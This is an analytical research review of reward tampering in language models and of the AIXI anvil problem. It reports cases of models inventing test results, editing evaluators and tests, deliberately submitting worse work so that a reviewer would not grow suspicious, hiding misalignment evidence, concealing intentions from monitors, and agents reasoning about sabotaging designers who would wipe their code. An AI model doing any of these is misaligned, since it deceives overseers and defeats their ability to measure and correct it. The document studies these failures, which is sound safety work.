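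*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) provides a clearer example of a false measurement. The paper introduces a set of tasks with shortcuts that a model might discover while working. In one task, the model has to prepare some data, train a small predictive model on it and report that model's accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, read the checking script and worked out that it never loaded the trained model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file. The submission passed the check, but a second, hidden check exposed it.

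This is input tampering if the figures count as a measurement of the trained model, as the designers intended. No model had been trained, so the figures could not depend on one. But a language model also writes the answers on which it is scored, and we would not call every false answer tampering. A model that makes up a country's capital when asked for it has just answered badly. The invented figures are different because they replaced a test that the language model was supposed to run.

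### Reviewers and users

There is less evidence that language models tamper with feedback. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case that Anthropic documented for its model Claude Mythos Preview. After gaining unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, the model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Reading the labels did not alter the reward process, but submitting the worse solution was an attempt to mislead a possible reviewer. OpenAI also told METR (2026) about incidents involving its model GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment.

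Whether these are cases of feedback tampering depends on what the developers would do with a reviewer's findings. If they would use the findings to correct the reward or retrain the model, a model that hides the evidence blocks a correction, as the gridworld agent does when it walks around the user. If they would do neither, the model has deceived someone without affecting a reward process.

The same question arises when a model misleads its users. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that the research organisation Transluce looked for cheating in real coding sessions. Transluce found that models often claimed more success than they had achieved or weakened the processes for monitoring and reviewing their work. Nearly 2% of the transcripts it examined contained severe cases. A user who believes a false claim of success may give the model a good rating, but this corrupts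 the model's feedback only if developers train on such ratings.

### Fitting the tests and finding the answers

Some common forms of cheating fit none of the three kinds of tampering because the model leaves the reward process unchanged. In special-casing, for example, the model writes a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without computing them. The tests run correctly and the program passes, but it fails on other inputs. This is gaming, as when an agent fills the goal area with rocks because the designer mistyped a sign in the reward function.

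*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) uses a similar boundary in its experiments. It counts special-casing as reward hacking whether the model got the expected outputs from a test file or from an example in the instructions. It does not count reading a test file, which the rules given to the models allow. Editing a test file does count, even if the model's program is correct. By Everitt and Hutter's definition, such an edit could also be tampering, since the designers assumed that nobody would change the tests. But if the program would have passed anyway, the model gained nothing from the edit, so we can't infer that it had an incentive to tamper.

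Many of the cases reported in 2026 involve models that find the answers instead of working them out. According to Rogero, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified the benchmark it was being tested on and then searched the internet for the answers. Anthropic found that this succeeded in two runs and failed in sixteen. In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about a hidden set of tests. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes another incident, in which agents attacked another company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how their scorer worked.

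Seeking information about a scorer is not in itself tampering, because it leaves the scoring rule, its input and any human feedback unchanged. A programmer who reads the tests may use them to understand the task and write a better program, or to work out how to disable the scorer, and tampers only by going on to disable it. Getting the information can still be harmful, for example if an agent breaks into a computer to read it, but the harm comes from the break-in.

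The table summarises the classification.

| Behaviour | What the model changes | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the evaluator with one that always reports success | The scoring program | Function tampering |
| Edits the tests or their expected outputs | The standard for a correct answer | Function tampering |
| Makes every comparison come out equal | A step in computing the score | Function tampering, though the boundary is debatable |
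| Stops the clock from waiting for the program | The time that the scorer receives | Input tampering |
| Invents the results of a test it should have run | A measurement that the scorer receives | Input tampering |
| Submits a worse solution to avoid suspicion | What a reviewer believes | Feedback tampering, if the review affects rewards or training |
| Writes a program that recognises the test inputs | Only its own submission | Gaming |
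| Copies a stored answer | Only its own submission | None of the three |

One run can involve several of these behaviours. For example, the program o3 wrote for the graphics processor both copied the answer and falsified the time. It is therefore difficult to tell how often models commit each kind of tampering when the figures count whole runs as honest or dishonest.

### How often models cheat

Published rates differ enormously, partly because researchers count different things.

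| Model and test | Reported rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 on HCAST, a set of software tasks | 0.7% of runs | Any reward hacking that METR found |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero on Thaman's tasks | 13.9% | Six kinds of exploit, including reading leaked answers |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode | About 80% of attempts | Attempted reward hacking, by various methods of stealing the grading rubric |
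| Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks | 63% of successful solutions | Solutions that the model retrieved instead of deriving, as judged by another AI model |

The last two figures come from Rogero, and neither measures tampering itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, warns against pooling rates like these. It recommends that researchers report what they count as one case, whether the model could see the tests or scoring code, and whether the behaviour continues after they close the loophole.

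How often a model cheats also depends on its opportunities. METR found reward hacking by o3 more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, as on HCAST. That would put the RE-Bench rate at about 30% of runs, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that seeing the entire scoring function may have made it easier to bypass and given the model the idea, but the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model on them with different supporting software. Thaman made environments harder to exploit and reduced the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, without making the models worse at the tasks. These figures imply a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. One change removed a folder of precomputed answers, which prevents a model from copying them but doesn't show whether it would still do so given the chance.

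Exploit rates also vary with how a model was trained. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same basic design and initial training on text, but V3 then learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero went through reinforcement learning. On Thaman's tasks, V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero had one of 13.9%. Their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman treats this as strong evidence of an association and does not claim to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.

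The rates also depend on how well researchers detect cheating. To look for cheating by o3, METR inspected unusually high scores on RE-Bench and had another model review the runs on HCAST. When METR tried both methods on the same runs from an earlier Claude model, each missed cases the other caught.

How researchers treat cheating can change their conclusions about a model's abilities. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

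### Whether the models foresaw the result

To replace an evaluator with one that always reports success, a model needs a fairly accurate understanding of how its score is produced. In METR's published examples, o3 described in its code or accompanying notes what the scorer would do and how its own changes would affect the result. Rogero also quotes an OpenAI model's private reasoning during training: "We can circumvent verify to always return true." The model made this prediction before acting, at a stage when a successful hack could earn it a reward.

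Models may also know that their users would object. After o3 produced its plan for the graphics processor, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its cheating was what users wanted. These answers are about what users want, so they don't show whether o3 correctly predicted its score.

METR also added various instructions to a task on which o3 often cheated. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to cheat.

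| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods that the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help researchers who work on Alzheimer's disease | 14 of 20 |

The differences are small for samples of this size, but o3 still cheated when given clearer instructions, so it is unlikely that it cheated only because it misunderstood what the user wanted.

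Some models make false predictions when they cheat. METR reports that many attempts at reward hacking failed. In one task with programming-contest problems, the model often assumed that the answers were stored somewhere and wrote code to read them, but no answers were stored. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model might have learned the habit from successful cheating during training. The model was wrong about its surroundings, not about itself, so this is not a predictive failure. A correct list of the files would have stopped that attempt, but the model might then have looked for a real loophole.

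A more relevant mistake would be for a model to think that it is still in training. METR points out that models receive no reward for their scores in its evaluations. An agent that wanted only reward, and understood this, would have no reason to cheat there. A model that cheats anyway may be acting out of habit, or it may want a high score or a completed task for its own sake. It may also wrongly believe that the score will be used to train it, in which case correcting that belief would remove the motive, and the cheating would be a predictive failure. Højmark and colleagues published a transcript in which a partly trained version of o3 speculated that its conversation might be part of training and wrote its code in the style it thought the grader would reward. They selected the transcript as an illustration and had trained this version on false documents about graders, so we cannot infer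 from it how common such mistakes are.

### What written reasoning can show

Much of this evidence comes from a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Thaman found no explicit rationale in 28% of reward-hacking episodes, and in the other 72% the rationale often presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rationale for the invented accuracy figures was that it had little time and needed to produce a valid submission. This may have been the real reason or only an acceptable way to describe the choice.

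A model can also act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of being graded, even though neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. They add that when a model writes about its grader, the reasoning often does not lead clearly to the final action.

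Penalizing a model whenever a monitor finds plans to cheat in its written reasoning could make that reasoning less informative. Rogero describes OpenAI research in which models trained this way could learn to hide their intentions while still cheating. METR warns that if blatant cheating disappears, developers should look more closely, because the models may just have become better at concealing it.

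### Whether trained models plan for reward

The results about standard RL agents may not apply to trained language models. Everitt and Hutter say they analyze only outer alignment, which is whether the training objective is the right one. They leave aside inner alignment, which is whether the trained model pursues that objective. They also model an agent that learns while it acts. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but do not work out the details.

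A model that edits a test file may therefore differ from the agent in the diagram. It may have learned that skipping a difficult test works, without any general interest in reward. This is close to Turner's objection that reward shapes a network without necessarily becoming its goal. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, investigated which description fits a model better by testing whether its behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change.

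The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then received a programming task that required a certain tool. To get access to the tool, they had to promise a supervisor never to use it. The table shows how often the copies broke the promise at an early and a late stage of o3's reinforcement learning, in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

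| Stage of training | Model believes the grader rewards completion | Model believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version followed what it believed the grader wanted, even when it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In this respect, it resembled a standard RL agent more than the early version did. The researchers had given both copies false beliefs about the grader, but these beliefs determined only which behaviour the model chose. If someone had corrected these beliefs, the model would presumably have followed the real grader instead.

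A second experiment used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks with automatic tests. Both had learned to get their reward on these tasks by modifying the test files, which is function tampering. Højmark and colleagues gave these models and the original models conflicting beliefs about which of two equivalent ways of writing a list the grader preferred. They then measured how far the models' choices shifted towards the supposed preference.

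| Model | Average shift before Redwood's training | Average shift afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The invented documents never mentioned test files, so a habit of editing test files would not by itself explain why gpt-oss-120b changed so much. That model seems to have learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders. Kimi K2.5 learned the same form of tampering but reacted much less to beliefs about the grader. The test may have suited Kimi less well because the documents were about OpenAI and Kimi comes from another company, but we would also expect this result if Kimi had mostly learned a narrow habit of editing test files. Two models can therefore tamper in the same way but differ greatly in how closely they resemble the agent in the diagrams.

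The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run, and training a model on invented documents may change more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding retraining. Both would follow the grader in these tests, but the second might stop once the grader could no longer affect it.

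Anthropic's research suggests another difference from the diagrams. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues studied models that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. According to Rogero, these models also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training with human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

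The researchers reduced the effect by telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model could then earn the same reward for the same hack while following its instructions. We would have no reason to expect this permission to change the model's behaviour elsewhere if we looked only at a diagram of its actions and rewards. Rogero notes that the technique has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works. But if it works even partly, what a model learns from tampering depends on both the reward and whether it had permission.

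## The anvil: an agent that cannot foresee its own destruction

Most of the tampering described so far would continue even if the agent understood itself perfectly. In the anvil problem, however, an agent comes to harm because it misunderstands itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI co-founder who named the problem, expected AIXI to eventually drop an anvil on its own head to see what would happen, because AIXI cannot conceive of an outside event changing its computations.

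### How AIXI plans

At each step, AIXI performs an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every computer program that could turn its actions into percepts. It discards the programs that contradict its history and, among the rest, gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer than another counts about a thousand times less.

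Together, the weighted programs give a probability ξ(e | h, a) that percept e will follow if AIXI takes action a after history h. The value of a history is

V(h) = max_a Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) × [r + V(h, a, e)],

where r is the reward contained in e. For each action, AIXI averages over the percepts that might follow, counting both the immediate reward and the value of the longer history that results. It then takes the action with the highest average. It calculates the value of the longer history with the same formula, and so on up to the last step it cares about.

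The maximum therefore appears again at every later step. AIXI's plan assumes that at each of these steps it will still be choosing, and will choose the best action. The programs only supply percepts, so none of them can replace a later maximum with a random action or no action. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI, as Demski and Garrabrant do, to a person playing a video game, who does not expect anything in the game to overwrite their way of playing.

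*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example, credited to Samuel Alexander, that is less drastic than the anvil. A robot cleans up after a nuclear accident, and in some rooms the radiation flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. Suppose that cleaning one of these rooms properly gives a reward of 1, waiting outside gives 0.2, and on half its visits the robot knocks over a barrel instead, for a reward of −1. The correct forecast for a visit is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so the robot should wait outside. AIXI's forecast is 1, because it plans to clean properly. Each time it knocks over a barrel, it learns only that doing so is bad, which it already knew, so it goes back in with the same plan.

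AIXI can still represent something close to death. In some of its programs, its actions stop having any effect, and others compute forever without producing another percept. Because of the second kind, the probabilities of the possible next percepts add up to less than 1, and the missing part adds nothing to the value. If they add up to 0.7, AIXI in effect gives a probability of 0.3 to receiving no more rewards. The dispute about the anvil is mostly about whether AIXI would give such programs enough weight before it was destroyed.

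### Bensinger's two charges

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that it would not. He presents the argument, much of it taken from Yudkowsky, as a dialogue with a fictional defender of AIXI. He charges AIXI with "immortalism", which is failing to take its own death into account, and with "preference solipsism", which is caring only about what comes in through its own input channel.

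The first criticism is based on AIXI's preference for short programs. Everything AIXI has experienced so far fits a program that keeps producing percepts. A program that produces the same percepts but stops when the anvil lands needs extra instructions, and nothing AIXI has experienced favours it. If those instructions took 20 bits, the program would start with about a millionth of the weight of the simpler one.

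The fictional defender suggests adding a special symbol for death and deleting every program that outputs anything else after it. Bensinger replies that this changes little, because a program that prints a familiar history followed by endless death symbols is still longer than one that continues the history as before. The defender points out that AIXI would continue 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 with 2 and then zeros. But an agent's experiences before it falls off a cliff do not look like a countdown, and its past punishments have always ended. Bensinger compares the agent to someone who has had a series of freak accidents with a toaster. This person might well expect another burn, but not that the universe will cease to exist the next time they make toast.

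One commenter on the post objected that AIXI's best programs would probably be models of physics. To predict that experience continues after an anvil has crushed AIXI's computer, such a model would have to treat that computer as special, which would make the program longer. Another commenter replied that every program AIXI considers must already treat the computer as special, because it has to predict what arrives there and not somewhere else. Wyeth later added that falling silent could sometimes be the most plausible hypothesis even for standard AIXI. The preference for short programs therefore makes it hard for AIXI to expect its own death, but it remains unclear how likely AIXI would consider that possibility after learning a great deal of physics.

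The second charge doesn't depend on any of this. Like Demski and Garrabrant, Bensinger expects AIXI to seize its reward button, and he adds that it would neutralise anyone who might stop it. In his dialogue, AIXI's defender objects that learning from reward and making predictions are separate issues.

Immortalism leads to a predictive failure. AIXI drops the anvil because it expects to keep receiving percepts afterwards, and dropping it is a mistake by AIXI's own objective. Preference solipsism leads to an evaluative failure, because AIXI correctly predicts that seizing the button will bring reward. An agent could have either fault without the other. For example, an agent that cared about the diamonds in the room rather than its inputs might still smash its own processor while clearing a path to the diamonds.

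### Teaching AIXI to keep away

AIXI might not need to understand death if its designers could teach it to avoid dangerous things. According to Bensinger, Hutter suggests having a person watch AIXI and press a reward button whenever it does the right thing. The person could lower the reward a little when AIXI starts to lift an anvil, and a little more as the anvil rises. AIXI is extremely good at extending patterns, so after several such hazards it should recognise new ones.

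Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn what its supervisors consider dangerous, not what is dangerous. If it met a hazard they would not recognise, it would correctly predict that nobody would punish it, and would see no reason to keep away. Small punishments may not deter it from jumping off a cliff, since it might suspect a large reward at the bottom. The punishment might have to be as large as all the reward AIXI could otherwise hope for, and fear of it could then dominate everything AIXI does. AIXI would also notice that punishments arrive only when a hand is near the button. If it went to the edge of the cliff unsupervised, it would find that nothing bad happened there.

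These objections are strongest when a single action is fatal and the supervisors have not foreseen it, and weaker when a hazard does limited damage first. One commenter imagined AIXI running on several computers that share their data and are in different places. Whenever someone destroys one, AIXI can no longer see or act in that place. It could learn from these partial losses to protect the remaining computers, even if it never modeled any of them as itself.

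Hutter also has a more general reply, which Wyeth summarised from their conversations in a comment under the same post. An agent with a camera sees its own actions, just as a person can see their own hand while writing. From this it can build a model of its body, including most of its hardware. The model may leave out the part that produces and stores the agent's choices, but Hutter does not expect this to matter in practice.

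People who believe in an immortal soul may have a similar gap in their model of themselves, but another commenter observed that they still wear helmets where heavy objects might fall. However, people have advantages that AIXI lacks. Bensinger points out that people who see others die infer that they can die too, because they think they are the same kind of thing. AIXI considers only computable programs, and no computable program behaves exactly as AIXI does, so it cannot fully model another AIXI. It would therefore have less reason to infer from another agent's destruction what its own would be like.

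### Mistakes that an agent can make only once

Several commenters thought Bensinger was blaming AIXI's self-model for a difficulty that every learner has. An agent that learns by trial and error can't learn from an action that destroys it. One commenter wrote that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago by "exactly that kind of mistake" if nobody had watched them. People survive because they inherit some fears and learn others from those around them. Even an agent that fully understood that it ran on a particular computer might not know what an anvil would do to it.

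Bensinger answers that an agent might drop the anvil for two different reasons. A newborn might do it because it has never seen anything dangerous happen to anyone, and AIXI might do it because its starting assumptions are wrong. More data would help the newborn but might not help AIXI. He adds that Hutter designed AIXI to make only mistakes caused by missing data, so a mistake caused by its assumptions would count against it as an ideal.

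The distinction is sound, but it only partly answers the objection. If a well-designed agent with equally little experience would make the same fatal mistake as AIXI, we can't infer anything about AIXI's assumptions from the mistake. To support his charge, Bensinger needs a case in which AIXI has ample evidence about what anvils do to computers and drops the anvil anyway.

### What AIXI makes of actions it did not choose

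The robot in the radioactive room seems to be such a case, since it survives every accident and so has many to learn from. Whether it learns depends on a detail that the usual definition of AIXI leaves open. The planning rule specifies which actions AIXI will choose, but not how it should continue after a history that contains actions it would never have chosen. If nothing can interfere with AIXI, no such history arises. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI would drop the anvil, until they noticed that they had been completing the definition differently.

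The simplest way to fill it is to have AIXI take its recorded actions as given and choose the best actions from there. It then behaves like a player who takes over the controller from a friend who has been playing badly. The player learns nothing about the rules of the game from the friend's bad moves. When the robot finds "knocked over the barrel" in its record, it concludes that someone made a bad move and that it will now make better ones.

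Wyeth and Hutter devised an alternative called "hardened AIXI", after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. At every step, this agent recomputes what it would have chosen at each earlier step and uses those choices as its record of past actions. The robot's history now contains its choice to clean, followed by the sight of its arm knocking over the barrel. It therefore attributes the accident to the room, where the command to clean leads to a spilled barrel half the time. The robot's forecast for a visit drops from 1 to 0, and it waits outside.

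Hardened AIXI might avoid the anvil for the same reason. If engineers first interfered with its processor in small, reversible ways, it could learn that physical changes to that object disrupt the connection between its choices and its movements. It could then infer that crushing the object would break the connection for good. This would require that it could observe its own movements and that the engineers prepared it before letting it near an anvil.

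Hardened AIXI still has a false self-model. It cannot represent that the processor computes its choices, and it plans as though it will keep making choices after the anvil lands, but without any effect. This is enough to make it avoid the anvil, because choices that have no effect earn it no more reward than making none. So an agent can be wrong about its own implementation without destroying itself, provided the error does not change the reward it expects.

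### An AIXI that predicts its own actions

A more direct remedy is to have AIXI treat its own actions as part of the world it predicts. Researchers had generally assumed this would fail but had not proved it. Wyeth and Hutter analyse the most obvious version, which they call joint AIXI.

Ordinary AIXI takes the actions as given and adjusts the weight of each hypothesis only by how well it predicts the percepts. Joint AIXI adjusts the weight by how well the hypothesis predicts the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the agent's own actions become evidence about what kind of world it is in.

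Because joint AIXI has to predict its own actions as well as its rewards, it can fail to learn even a very simple environment. For example, an agent might send a 0 or a 1 at each step and receive the same digit back as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this easily, because "copy the action" is a short program that is always right. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the complete run of correct copies falls towards 0. Its predictions never settle down. No program can generate these sequences of actions, so no hypothesis that has to predict both the actions and the rewards can get the whole history right.

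The probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the possible next symbols may add up to less than 1, as in ordinary AIXI. An adjustment called normalisation divides each one by their total, so 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with this change, joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment in their class, as long as the environment keeps producing percepts. This means the probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1, whatever actions it takes.

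The missing 0.2 in this example is the probability that no further symbol will come. Normalisation removes that possibility, so the version that learns reliably also assigns probability 1 to its sequence continuing. This is awkward for an agent that is supposed to foresee its own end, though it could still predict an endless run of blank percepts.

Wyeth and Hutter show this failure in a worst case, where an imaginary adversary chooses the actions. A real joint AIXI would choose its own actions and might never produce a harmful sequence. They leave open whether it would learn to behave well in ordinary environments. They also doubt that the positive result extends to environments with chance events, but they have not proved that it doesn't.

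Joint AIXI also plans as if it will choose the best action at every later step. It uses its past actions as evidence, but it does not predict that it might act badly in the future. Wyeth addresses this with an agent that chooses only its next action and predicts its later ones from experience. If the robot has often knocked over barrels in a certain room, this agent expects to do so again and stays out.

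An agent can make such predictions only if its hypotheses can describe the agent itself. Wyeth uses a reflective oracle for this, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. The agent is still an idealisation with unlimited computing power, like AIXI.

Predicting its own actions can keep an agent from pursuing its goal. Wyeth illustrates this with an agent that wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. AIXI would jump in because it assumes that it will go on to swim. An agent that instead predicts its later actions, and has never been in the water, may be unsure that it will swim and may never leave the shore. Wyeth offered a theorem that such an agent acts almost optimally if it trusts itself enough, but he has since marked the theorem as broken. AIXI's assumption about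 its future choices is therefore useful for an agent that will remain in control, although it is false for one near a falling anvil.

### Correcting the self-model

The test introduced at the start for telling predictive from evaluative failures can be carried out in three steps:

1. Write down the agent's objective and keep it fixed.
2. Replace every false prediction about the agent's hardware, code or future actions with a true one, and leave its other beliefs alone.
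3. Work out which plan now scores highest. If it still includes the harmful behaviour, the failure is evaluative.

In an example invented for this report, a standard RL agent has ten steps left. It can do honest work for a reward of 0.5 per step, or safely clip a wire to its reward sensor for 0.9 per step. It can also cut into its own processor to reach the circuit that registers reward. It predicts that this will yield 1 per step, but the cut would destroy it before any reward arrives.

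| Plan | Predicted total, false self-model | Predicted total, correct self-model | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Clip a wire to the sensor | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Cut into the processor | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The agent with the false self-model cuts into its processor and receives nothing, while the agent with the correct one clips the wire. Correcting the self-model stops the agent from destroying itself but not from tampering, so the designers still get no work. They would have to change the objective to get any. An agent that maximised the intended reward in the last column would do the work without tampering.

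Whether the correction helps the designers depends on the agent's other options. If the wire yielded only 0.4 per step, for a total of 4, the corrected agent would do honest work instead, for a total of 5. It still would not be trustworthy, because it would switch to the wire as soon as the wire yielded more than 0.5 per step.

Designers may prefer the agent that destroys itself. A commenter on Bensinger's post argued that a "suicidally foolish" AIXI is only a waste of money, while a hostile AI could threaten everyone. In the example, the owners of the agent with the false self-model lose a processor. The corrected agent is still running after ten steps, and its interests still conflict with its owners' interests.

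An agent may destroy itself even when it predicts the consequences correctly. Suppose the designers subtract 1 from every reward, perhaps to make the agent hurry. Honest work now totals −5 and the wire −1. An agent that has destroyed its processor receives nothing, which counts as 0, so cutting into the processor is the best plan even with a perfectly accurate self-model. The designers might not expect this, because subtracting the same amount from every reward doesn't change which plan is best when all plans last equally long. Correcting the agent's self-model doesn't prevent the self-destruction in this case, because the failure is evaluative rather than predictive.

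### Agents that know they can be rewritten

An agent with an accurate self-model may tamper more effectively because it understands what could stop it. Ring and Orseau examine this by making the agents mortal in their paper on the delusion box. The environment now stores the agent's code and can read and overwrite it. An imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs whatever code is stored there.

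AIXI plans as if it will take the best action at every later step, whereas a mortal agent plans around the action its code will select at that step, whatever the code has become by then. If the environment is going to replace the code with code that chooses badly, the agent expects to choose badly from then on. It therefore has the self-knowledge that Bensinger says AIXI lacks.

Ring and Orseau compare these agents with a "survival agent", whose only goal is to keep its original code. Its utility is 1 at each step when its code is intact and 0 otherwise. According to their Statement 5, this agent will stop exploring in some environments. Once it considers it likely enough that an action would delete its code for one step, it never tries that action again. If the danger later disappeared, the agent would never find out, and it might miss information that would have helped it survive.

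Ring and Orseau argue in Statement 6 that, under certain conditions, an optimal reinforcement learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like the survival agent. As long as the agent has its original code, it can program the box to give it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. In the case they consider, the only other code it could end up with belongs to a "simpleton" that makes the box output 0. The agent therefore receives 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is how they define the survival agent's utility. Since the two agents have the same utility, they will choose the same actions if they also have the same knowledge.

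The same reasoning applies to the agent with the wire. Suppose its designers will notice the tampering and wipe its code after the third step. It would then collect 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 instead of 9. If it could prevent this by spending two steps on sabotage, during which it received no reward, it would collect 8 × 0.9 = 7.2. An agent with an accurate self-model can predict that it would gain 4.5 by resisting its designers. An agent that expected to keep receiving reward after its code was wiped would have no such reason to resist.

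Statement 6 covers a narrow case in which the agent already knows its environment, only two programs are possible, and the box changes the reward without hiding the rest of the world. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect the same of agents that have to learn, but they do not prove it. Their goal-seeking agent can use the box only by blinding itself to the rest of the world, so it cannot watch for threats. They suggest it might first seek safety by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and only then use the box.

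### Damage to the reward process that the agent did not foresee

An agent can also damage its reward process without meaning to, like the robot that floods the cabinet containing its reward computer. This is tampering under a literal reading of Everitt and Hutter's 2021 definition, but it would be an accident under their 2019 version.

The analysis of instrumental goals covers fewer cases than the definition. It leaves out a flood that lowers the observed reward, for example, because such a flood is not a goal for the agent.

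The test from the ten-step example shows how such accidents relate to deliberate tampering. One diamond and three rocks lie outside the room, and the correct weights are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can earn a reward of 1 by bringing in only the diamond. The table shows what a standard RL agent would do about the hose if it learned exactly how the water would change its weights.

| Effect of the water | Best observed reward afterwards | What the agent does once it understands |
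|---|---|---|
| Diamond weight changes from +1 to −1 | 0 | Keeps the hose away |
| Rock weight changes from −1 to −2 | 1 | Has no reason to care either way |
| Rock weight changes from −1 to +1 | 4 | Floods the cabinet on purpose |

The first accident is a predictive failure, since the agent would have avoided it if it had known what was in the cabinet. In the second case, better knowledge doesn't change the agent's incentives. The agent might flood the cabinet again because that is the quickest way to clean, so the designers would have to give it a separate reason to be careful. The third case begins as an accident, but the correction turns it into deliberate tampering.

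An agent that learns by trial and error, like the networks in REALab, could flood the cabinet by accident and then make a habit of it without ever finding out about the computer. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much causal understanding an agent needs to act on an instrumental goal, and note that competence often comes before comprehension.

Accidents also call for different precautions. A waterproof cabinet protects the weights from a flood that the agent does not expect, whereas removing the incentive to change them does not. A capable agent might find a way to open the cabinet, but that does not matter here because this agent isn't trying to get in.
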